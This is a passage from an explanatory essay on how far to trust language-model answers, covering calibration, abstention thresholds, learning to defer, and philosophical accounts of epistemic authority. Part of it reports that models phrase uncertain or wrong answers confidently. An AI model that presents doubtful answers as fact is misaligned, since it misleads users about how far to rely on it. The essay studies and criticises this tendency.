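Language models' error rates have been well above the lower figure, and sometimes above both. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight versions of ChatGPT, all now old, draft legal documents. They found that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were to cases that didn't exist or didn't match the name given. The lowest rate was 1.23%, for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so there was more to check.

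But a lawyer is punished for a false citation only if someone notices it. If one in ten false citations led to a $3,000 fine, checking would save money only when more than 24% of citations were false. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would then do better not to check GPT-5.1's citations, even though a false one could make the client lose the case.

Automatic checkers reduce the work of checking but don't remove it. The best one that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested, GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs and similar texts. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and judging by its scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. Errors are rarer in ordinary briefs, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false.

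Researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed about 712 court decisions about AI-invented material at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. The database includes only errors that somebody caught, and the increase may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by courts.

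When lawyers don't check their citations, the work passes to opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges. Some lawyers have told courts they didn't have time to check, but the people who must then do it are also short of time, and they didn't choose to use the model. The $39,000 order compensated for part of that work, since the money went to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

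## How does the model's stated confidence change the answer?

Checking every answer takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. You can ask a language model to give its confidence with each answer, such as 80% that two medicines are safe together. These figures are more useful if they are accurate, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

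### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose you are right 75% of the time on some kind of question, and you can use one of two models. The constant model always gives a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time. The varied model gives a confidence of 95% on half the questions and is right on 95% of them. On the other half, it gives a confidence of 65% and is right on 65% of them. Its overall accuracy is also 80%.

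Both models are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. But only the varied model's confidence scores help separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The constant model gives every answer the same score.

With the constant model, you can't do better than always deferring, which makes you right 80% of the time. With the varied model, you can defer when its confidence is 95% and use your own answer when it is 65%. You will then be right 95% of the time on half the questions and 75% on the other half, or 85% overall.

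Calibration on its own is easy to achieve. A model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. A model can also be badly calibrated and still discriminate between right and wrong answers. If it gave 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one, you would know which answers to follow once you noticed the pattern.

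The gain from 80% to 85% assumes you are right 75% of the time on both halves. If the model's hard questions are hard for you too, you might be right on 85% of the questions where its confidence is 95% and only 65% of the others. Your average would still be 75%, but using your own answers on the hard half would gain you nothing.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome that Li and colleagues used for forecasts, here with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant model has a gap of 0.2 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, so its score is

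0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

For the varied model, the same calculation gives 0.0475 on the questions at 95% and 0.2275 on those at 65%. The average is 0.1375, which is better than the constant model's score even though both models are right equally often.

You can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. It is 0 for both models.
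- Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. It is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. It is 0 for the constant model. The varied model's accuracy is always 15 percentage points from its average, so its resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225.

The two scores therefore differ only in resolution, the part that measures discrimination. But when models differ in accuracy, a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than the varied model, although you can't use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt.

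The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that you get the best expected score by reporting your true probability. If an answer has a chance p of being right and you report c, your expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²,

which is lowest when c equals p. Not every reasonable-looking measure works this way. Suppose you took the plain gap between confidence and outcome instead of the squared gap. For an answer with a 65% chance of being right, reporting 65% would give an expected gap of 0.455, but reporting 100% would give 0.35. A model trained to minimise the plain gap would learn to exaggerate.

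Researchers often measure discrimination alone with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant model, which is no better than chance, and about 0.73 for the varied model.

### Overconfidence

Suppose a third model is right as often as the varied model, but gives its confidence as 85% instead of 65% on the hard half. You are right only 75% of the time, so if you believe the 85%, you will defer on those questions too. Your accuracy on them falls from 75% to 65%, and your overall accuracy falls from 85% to 80%.

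A fourth model states 95% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time. The table compares all four. "Average gap" is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show how often you would be right if you deferred whenever the model's confidence was above 75%.

| Model | Average gap | Brier score | AUROC | Taking its confidence at face value | After correcting it |
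|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (80%) | 0 points | 0.16 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Varied (95% or 65%) | 0 points | 0.1375 | 0.73 | 85% | 85% |
| Overconfident (95% or 85%) | 10 points | 0.1575 | 0.73 | 80% | 85% |
| Always 95% | 15 points | 0.1825 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |

You can correct the overconfident model if you know its bias and the bias is consistent. If you find that 130 of 200 answers given at 85% confidence were right, you can read "85%" as 65% from then on. The model is then as useful as the varied one. Correcting the model that always gives 95% only turns it into the constant model, because relabelling can't separate answers that all have the same score. Poor discrimination is therefore a more serious fault than poor calibration, provided you have the records to correct the calibration.

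Checking whether a model is overconfident takes a reasonably large record of its answers. With only 20 answers given at 85% confidence, a model that is really right 65% of the time at that level could easily score anywhere from 45% to 85%, so you might not notice the overconfidence.

Training can improve a model's calibration without improving its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for right answers minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, a measure of discrimination, didn't rise. The model started out giving high confidence to nearly everything and mostly switched between the same few numbers. It rarely gave low confidence, so it had little chance to learn when doing so would bring a higher reward.

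One proposed remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidences beforehand. Each training example gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the attempt was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right attempt and 30% for a wrong one. The average target is still 60%, so the model learns to separate right from wrong attempts without becoming overconfident. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods tested.

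### When a model should decline to answer

A model could also use its confidence to decide when to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or reply "I don't know". C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970, for pattern-recognition programs. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the program should answer only if

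p > 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining to answer carries a penalty of 0.2 and a wrong answer a penalty of 1, so a program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. A model that states 96% confidence when the true figure is 88% does no harm here, because it should answer either way. Confidence therefore has to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

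The rule can fail if the model's stated confidence is inaccurate near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. In the medicines example, if the model were overconfident about safety, you might accept "harmful" at 70% confidence but "safe" only at 90%.

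Most tests of language models don't reward abstaining. According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they usually give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then never lower the score. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty L for each wrong answer, and telling the model what it is. A model gains by answering when p − (1 − p) × L is above 0, so the threshold is

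t = L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 3, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Telling a model the threshold doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions, which rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed how often they abstained. Larger models may do better, though probably not well enough. Moon notes that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they would all have scored higher by never answering.

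Asking the model for its confidence and applying a threshold yourself may work better than letting the model decide when to abstain. Moon corrected the models' stated confidence using questions with known answers, and accepted an answer only if the corrected confidence was above the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, Moon accepted 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. Models that could reply "I abstain" answered only 7% of the questions and scored lower overall.

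The correction didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon based it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, which asked about both famous and obscure subjects, the result at a threshold of 75% was worse than accepting no answers. When Moon swapped the two sets, the correction was too cautious but still useful at 50%.

### Learning which questions to pass to a person

Chow's rule gives abstaining a fixed loss, but if a person answers instead, the loss depends on how likely that person is to be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a system meant only to minimize errors should pass a question on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts, the system should compare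 the model with the expert most likely to be right on that question.

If you are right 75% of the time on every question, this is the same as Chow's rule with c = 0.25, and the varied model should pass you every question on which its confidence is 65%. If you are instead right 90% of the time on half of those questions and 60% of the time on the other half, the model should pass you only the first half and answer the rest itself. This raises overall accuracy from 85% to 86.25%.

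Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study the same problem when a cheap model can pass questions to an expensive one. The best rule is to pass a question on if

P(expensive model right) − P(cheap model right) > cost of using the expensive model.

Using only the cheap model's confidence to decide when to send a question to the expensive model works well if the expensive model is about equally reliable on everything. It can work badly if the expensive model is a specialist, because the cheap model will also send it questions outside its field. It also wastes money on questions that nobody can answer reliably, since the cheap model's confidence can be low on those too.

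A system can learn whether to use the model or the expert by training on past questions, the expert's answers and the correct answers. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the rule for passing on questions together, so the model can specialize in what the expert does badly. In one of their examples, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the cases fits both groups badly. If the expert handles the larger group, the model can fit the smaller one well.

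Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider a system that has no such records at the start and has to share busy experts. It should pass a question on when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

If an error means a loss of 100 and asking a pharmacist means a loss of 10, the threshold for deferring to the model is 90% confidence. The loss from asking includes the delay to later questions, so if a long queue raises it to 30, the threshold falls to 70%.

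The system gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. Like a person who stops checking, it could overestimate the model's accuracy after a few lucky answers and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate until there are enough reviews to justify a higher one. You could do the same with a new model by treating its stated 80% confidence as a lower chance of being right until you have checked many answers given with that confidence.

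### Calibrated on average, wrong when you disagree

A calibrated model that states 80% confidence is right on 80% of all the questions where it states that confidence, including those where you agree with it. When you disagree on a yes-or-no question, your answer is evidence against the model's. If you are right 75% of the time and your errors are independent of the model's at each confidence level, its chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 95% to 86%, from 80% to 57%, or from 65% to 38%.

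If your errors and the model's aren't independent, your confidence and the model's may not be enough to decide whom to follow. The theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that even natural rules, such as averaging the two probabilities or siding with whoever is more confident, come with no guarantees.

For example, suppose you feel sure about half of the medicine pairs, mostly common ones, and are right 90% of the time. You feel unsure about the rarer ones and are right 70% of the time. The model states 80% confidence on every pair and is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated too. But it is always right about the common medicines and right only 60% of the time about the rare ones.

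| | You feel sure | You feel unsure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your confidence and accuracy | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Model's confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy if you follow whoever is more confident | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy if you do the opposite | 100% | 70% | 85% |

Going with the more confident party makes you right 75% of the time, less often than either you or the model alone. You would do much better by following the model when you feel sure and your own answer when you don't, but hardly anyone would think of trying that. Peng and colleagues build cases of this kind in their proof. For each party, they find a pair of probabilities at which the rule overrules that party, construct questions on which this is a mistake, and combine these sets of questions.

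Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person becomes more inclined to answer "harmful" as their own or the model's confidence in harm rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated model.

In the example, when the model answers "safe", the chance of harm falls as your own confidence that the medicine is harmful rises. If you are 70% sure of harm, the chance is about 61%, assuming that your errors on the rare medicines are independent of the model's. If you are 90% sure, the chance is 0%, because the model is never wrong about common medicines.

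Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence human-aligned if the true chance of harm never falls when your confidence in "harmful" or the model's rises and neither falls. They prove that with perfect alignment, some best possible policy never becomes less likely to choose "harmful" under the same conditions.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model's figure separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, you would first tell the system how likely you think harm is. When the model's original answer was "safe", the system would give a 61% chance of harm if you had said 70%, and 0% if you had said 90%. You would be right 85% of the time if you followed the corrected figures. But the system would need records of your confidence on many past questions, which ordinary chatbots don't have.

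Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this effect in 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or naming the city in a photograph. The AI's advice improved people's predictions on all four, but people with advice did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was nearly perfect. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that alignment was the reason.

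*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. In each round of a card game, people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers varied how closely people's confidence aligned with the AI's by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, red cards tended to be overrepresented among the cards shown when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's probability suggested, and underrepresented when it had more.

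People whose first guess was the worse bet switched to the better one more often in the better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. The AI was equally well calibrated in all these groups, so calibration can't explain the difference. Multicalibration seems like a sound idea, but so far it has helped much less. It reduced the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but people chose the better colour only about 2 points more often.

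### Where a confidence figure comes from

There are several ways to get a confidence from a language model, and they can give different figures for the same answer.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it tends to be high. Wang and colleagues found that three small models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and that even their wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

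You can also use the probabilities the model assigns to its own text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, or averaging those logarithms. Multiplying penalises long answers. If each token has a probability of 95%, a two-token answer scores 90% and a twenty-token answer scores 36%, though the longer one may be no less likely to be true. Averaging removes this penalty, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer.

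Both versions measure how likely the wording is. A model might put all its probability on answers that mean two medicines are safe together, but split it between "safe", "no known interaction" and "fine to combine", so that each wording gets only part of the total. To avoid this, you can show the model its answer in a new chat, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability it gives to "yes". Moon's corrected figures came from this method. But many chatbots don't show users these probabilities.

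Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's probabilities. You ask the same question several times in separate chats, take the most common answer, and use the share of replies that agree with it as the confidence. Kalai and colleagues tried a version with two replies, in which the model abstained if it judged them inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models they tested, but also reduced the number of right answers. Repeated sampling costs more because you pay for every reply, and it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. If nine out of ten replies agree, the answer isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right.

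Whichever method you use, the resulting score is best interpreted by checking how often answers with that score have been right on similar questions. If answers on which nine replies agreed were right 70% of the time, that level of agreement suggests a 70% chance that a new answer is right.

### Confident wording

Most people who use a chatbot see only its wording, which may not match its confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that gives 50 trivia answers at 70% confidence and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every answer reads as a statement of fact. Someone who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time.

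DeVilling blames a common training method in which people rate a model's answers, because raters tend to prefer complete, confident answers to admissions of uncertainty. He concludes that calibration measures the wrong thing. That goes too far, because the problem in his example is that the reader never sees the score, and a calibrated score would be very useful to a reader who could see it.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which GPT-3, an early language model, learned to express its confidence in ordinary language with some accuracy. Without such training, a model's cautious or confident wording doesn't necessarily reflect how likely it is to be right. DeVilling suggests that a model state an answer plainly when its confidence is above 90%, qualify it between 60% and 80%, and openly admit doubt below 60%.

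Even wording that matches the model's confidence loses information. Under DeVilling's scheme, an answer at 65% confidence and one at 78% would both come with a qualification. If you are right 75% of the time, you should follow the model at 78% but not at 65%, so you would need to ask for the percentage.

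## Should the model's answer replace your judgement or be added to it?

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that two medicines you take are harmful together, and a language model that is more accurate than you gives a figure of 80%. You could replace your estimate with the model's, which philosophers call preemption. Or you could treat the model's estimate as one more piece of evidence and weigh it with everything else you know, which is called the total evidence view. Philosophers developed both positions for human experts, and some have recently applied them to AI.

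### The case for replacing your own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemption in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces your other reasons. The reason doesn't depend on what the belief is, so if the authority had believed the opposite, you should have too. Someone is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you will do better by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski says she aims to show that believing on authority can be rational even for people who value their autonomy.

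You still remember the reasons that an authority preempts. If you once read that the medicines are safe together, you will remember that after the model answers "harmful", but it should no longer affect what you conclude about them.

Zagzebski's main argument, the track-record argument, comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do on some class of questions, and you give its verdicts extra weight but still sometimes go with your own judgement. You then make mistakes as rarely as the authority does when you follow it, but as often as before when you contradict it. So you can match its record only by following it every time.

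With the two medicines, the model is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If you follow the model in three out of four disagreements, chosen at random, you will be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% if you always follow it.

But people don't choose their disagreements at random. In the earlier example with 600 questions, someone who overrode the model only when they felt sure got 550 right, compared with 540 for always deferring. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposes a similar policy of deferring except when you are certain the authority is wrong.

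Bokros, whose work Lange cites, defends the track-record argument by defining authority one claim at a time. On this definition, the model is an authority for you on a claim only if you expect it to be more accurate than you on that claim. If you can reliably pick out a group of claims that the model gets wrong, you are the better judge of those claims, so the model isn't an authority on them. In the example, you were right on 95% of the questions where you felt sure and the model on 90%, so the model wasn't an authority for you on those questions.

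This saves the argument. You should defer wherever the model is better than you, but you still have the hard task of working out where that is.

Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, suggests suspending judgement when you and the authority disagree, since this lowers your error rate below the authority's. In 100 pairs of medicines, you would suspend judgement on 34, avoiding 7 of the model's mistakes but giving up 27 of its right answers. By Chow's rule for abstaining, this is worthwhile only if leaving a question open is less than about a fifth as bad as getting it wrong. Bokros objects that suspending judgement is less accurate than adopting the authority's view, if suspending means assigning a probability of 50%. On those 34 pairs, a probability of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while the model's 90% has a score of 0.175 (lower is better).

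### The case for adding the answer to what you know

Even when you should act on the model's answer, it can be a mistake to adopt its probability. As the medicines example showed, the answer is more likely to be right when you agree with it than when you disagree. If you ignored your own opinion, you would be too confident in the answer when you disagreed and not confident enough when you agreed.

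How much your opinion adds depends on whether the model has already taken your evidence into account. If you and the model relied on the same leaflet, adding your opinion to the model's would count the leaflet twice. Bokros thinks it is very rare for a layperson both to have relevant evidence that an expert hasn't considered and to be able to judge it as well as the expert would.

This is much less convincing for a chatbot, which may have been trained on every leaflet but usually has no information about you except what you typed. If you have kidney disease and didn't mention it, you have evidence that the model lacks. Elga distinguishes experts, whose probabilities you simply adopt, from gurus, whose probabilities you adopt only after allowing for what you know and they don't. You should treat the model as a guru and use the probability it would give if you had mentioned the disease.

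In an example from Bokros, an amateur detective finds a clue that the police don't have, and has to guess what the chief inspector would make of it. With a chatbot you don't have to guess, because you can tell it the missing fact and ask again.

You will also rarely be certain that the model is a better judge of a particular claim than you are. Bokros therefore recommends a weighted average:

your new probability = P(model is better) × model's probability + P(model is not better) × your old probability.

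If you are 95% sure that the model is the better judge, its estimate of 80% and your estimate of 30% combine to give 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5%. If you are only 70% sure, the result is 65%. Your own estimate has no weight only if you are certain that the model is better. Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right in nearly all cases, although with a real expert your own opinion should make very little difference.

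The formula assumes that you have no evidence that the better judge lacks. If you and the model start from even odds and each reach 80% from separate evidence, the average of your estimates is still 80%. But the two pieces of evidence together raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

The total evidence view is too demanding to follow exactly. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines opening a weather app and finding a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London. To update by Bayes' theorem, you would need to know beforehand how likely the app was to report exactly 30% if a hurricane was coming and how likely if one wasn't, which most people in London have never considered.

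You could instead simply adopt the 30% as your own estimate. Roussos points out that this treats the forecast as calibrated, which it may not be. Adopting it is still reasonable if you expect the forecast to be better than your own guess and don't know whether it tends to be too high or too low. If you do know, you should correct for that bias.

### Absurd advice and other objections

In the most discussed objection to preemption, a doctor you have always trusted tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's verdict replaces all your reasons, you seem to have no grounds left for refusing. Zagzebski replies that you can be more confident that you shouldn't take the pills than that the doctor is a reliable guide to your health. Bokros adds that under preemption you can either defer to the doctor or stop treating the doctor as an authority.

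Bokros suggests choosing between them by comparing how likely each was beforehand. If you thought there was a 1% chance that you had misjudged the doctor, but only a one-in-a-million chance that you should ever take 4,000 pills an hour, it is much more reasonable to conclude that you misjudged the doctor.

This comparison leaves out how often a bad doctor would give such strange advice. If one bad doctor in 1,000 would, the odds are 10 to 1 that you misjudged the doctor. If only one in 100,000 would, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the pills, assuming that a good doctor always recommends them when they are needed. Language models sometimes make bizarre mistakes, so an absurd answer from one is usually good evidence that it has made a mistake.

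This reply makes preemption much more plausible but, as Bokros accepts, also brings it closer to the total evidence view. You now use what you already know about pills to decide whether to defer, even if that knowledge no longer counts once you do.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger objects that preemption is a mistake when you and the authority already agree. You may have good reasons for your belief, and under preemption you would replace them with the fact that the authority shares it. You would still believe the right thing, but no longer for reasons that help you understand it. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps you see how much weight each of your own reasons deserves. Understanding is valuable if you will face similar questions later without help, though it may matter less if you only need to know whether to take a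 pill tonight.

*Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) argues that the track-record argument, which Raz developed for political authority, doesn't carry over to belief. The two do differ, since a law can give you a reason to drive on the left just by being the law, but nobody can make two medicines safe by believing that they are. But the arithmetic of the track-record argument doesn't depend on this difference, so it still favours following the better source when you know nothing else about the case.

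Some philosophers defend a narrower kind of preemption. Hexsel argues in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that you may rationally disagree with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases.

### Can a layperson tell when to withhold deference?

Lange argues that the objections to preemption are even stronger for AI. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered their reasons. It also shows no hesitation or self-doubt, so its mistakes are harder to notice than a person's. And a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis from a program gives up their own reasons without getting any in return. The last two points apply less to language models, which will give reasons and a confidence level if you ask. But they can also give persuasive reasons and high confidence for wrong answers.

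Lange proposes that you should defer to an AI authority unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- You have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

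Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but if none of the conditions holds, you defer, as a preemptionist would. The conditions are therefore very important, which raises the question of whether someone who knows less than the model can apply them.

The condition about disagreement is the easiest to apply, because you can ask a pharmacist or a second model without knowing anything about medicines yourself. You still need some idea of how reliable the second source is. As the earlier example with two models showed, disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement may only mean that both models made the same mistake.

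The condition about your own reasons is harder to apply. You know what you left out of your question, but you may not know that it matters. Someone who drinks grapefruit juice every morning may not know that it affects some medicines. You may also think you have a good reason when you don't. So it is better to tell the model your reason and ask again than to override its answer straight away.

A layperson can hardly apply the other two conditions without help. If you know little about the subject, you will notice few of a model's errors. A general chatbot also doesn't come with a list of the subjects it is reliable on. Published tests can help with both conditions, but every model keeps making some kinds of error. If any recurring error ruled out deference, you would never defer to anything, so the condition about recurring errors needs a threshold.

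The conditions also leave open what to do instead of deferring. If a second source disagrees with the model and you fall back on your own judgement, you may well do worse than by following the model. For a layperson, the conditions are better reasons to check an answer than to override it.

Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its area, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to tell when not to trust it. Lange says some medical imaging systems come close. These requirements are sensible for a hospital choosing a system but too strict for someone at home whose only alternative is a worse guess.

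### Experts who doubt themselves

Elga's rule for his weather forecaster is an example of a principle called Reflection:

P(rain, given that the expert's probability of rain is x) = x.

If an expert gives an 80% chance, it is sensible for you to do the same as long as the expert is a calibrated forecaster and you know nothing else relevant. But this rule fails as a general account of deference because it doesn't work for experts who doubt their own expertise.

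Suppose you want to defer to whichever of two pharmacists, Ana and Ben, knows more about medicines, but you don't know which of them does. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that she does. Now suppose that Ana does know more. On that supposition, you must be 100% sure that she knows more, but Reflection requires you to adopt all her opinions, including her 80%. You can't do both, so Reflection makes it impossible to defer to an expert who might have such doubts, even though a little self-doubt is usually a good sign in an expert.

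Some philosophers have proposed a principle called New Reflection, under which you adopt the opinion the expert would have if they learned they were the expert. Ana would then be 100% sure as well, so the contradiction disappears.

New Reflection is too weak. *Deference Done Better* gives an example in which either A or B is true, and you think they are equally likely. You know that the "expert" always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. If you hear that the expert gives A 20%, you can work out that A is true, and so could the expert if you told them whose opinion it was. You would then agree, as New Reflection requires. But you would be foolish to let the expert bet for you, because they would lose every time.

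### Total trust

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein, Salow, Husic and Fitelson instead propose that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you expect to do at least as well using the expert's probabilities as using your own. This allows for experts with doubts. Suppose the expert gives A 90% whenever A is true, and gives B 80% whenever B is true. You think A and B are equally likely, so the expert is always closer to the truth than you are, and you should be happy to let them decide. But if you learn that they give A 90%, you can be certain that A is true, so you shouldn't stop at 90% as Reflection requires.

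The paper proves that you prefer to use the expert's probabilities for every decision if and only if you meet a condition called total trust. Under this condition, for any quantity and any number t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should become at least t, and likewise for "at most t". For example, if you learn only that the expert's probability of rain is at least 75%, yours should be at least 75% too.

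Thresholds matter because they determine how we act on probabilities. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains. An expert who bets for you will buy it whenever their probability of rain is above 72%. You should be happy with this if it rains on more than 72% of those occasions. If it rains less often, you will lose money on average, even if the expert is excellent in other ways.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every proper scoring rule. A better Brier score alone isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, you think a claim is 40% likely. Half the time, the expert gives it 90%, and it is true in 80% of those cases. The other half of the time, the expert gives it 40%, and it is always false. The expert's expected Brier score is 0.165, much better than your 0.24. But suppose you let the expert decide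 whether to buy you an 85-cent ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The expert will buy it whenever they give 90%, and you will lose 5 cents each time on average. You would do better deciding for yourself, because at 40% you would never buy it.

Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough either. In another of the paper's examples, a bet pays +29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three situations you are in. You trust the expert's probability for every claim about which situation it is. But the expert will take the bet whatever their probabilities turn out to be, and you expect to lose 0.26 on it. Small differences between several probabilities can add up to a bad decision, so a model that is good at separating "harmful" from "safe" may be a worse guide when an interaction can be absent, mild or dangerous.

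### The overconfident forecaster

You can totally trust someone about one subject and ignore them on others. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. You know how often she gives each probability of rain and how often it rains after each forecast.

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
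| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before you hear from Alice, your probability of rain is 40%, the average of the last column weighted by the middle one. If you learn that she gives 75%, you should move to 70%, because you know she is slightly overconfident at that level. So you don't follow Reflection, but you do totally trust her about rain. If you learn only that her probability is at least 75%, yours should be exactly 75%, because those days include the ones when she gives 100% and is always right.

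We can check this with tickets that pay $1 if it rains. The table gives your average profit if you decide without Alice, if you let her decide, and if you hear her probability and then decide for yourself.

| Price of ticket | Without Alice | Alice decides | You hear Alice, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 30 cents | 32 cents | 32 cents |
| 30 cents | 10 cents | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| 50 cents | 0 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
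| 72 cents | 0 | 1.2 cents | 1.9 cents |

At all four prices, letting Alice decide is better than deciding without her. At 72 cents, however, it is better still to hear her estimate and then decide for yourself. She buys a ticket when her estimate is 75%, but you know that the real chance is then 70%, so you buy only when her estimate is 100%.

This helps to settle the disagreement between preemption and total evidence. You can prefer Alice's judgement to your own for every decision about rain and still have something to add once you hear it. You should let her decide if you have to hand over the decision in advance, but if you can hear her first and you know her record, you should combine her judgement with your own.

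Total trust is compatible with only a little overconfidence. If it rained on just 65% of the days when Alice gave rain a 75% chance, it would rain on 71% of the days when she gave it at least a 75% chance. She would still buy tickets at 72 cents, and you would lose an average of about half a cent per ticket offered.

### Why a higher hit rate isn't enough

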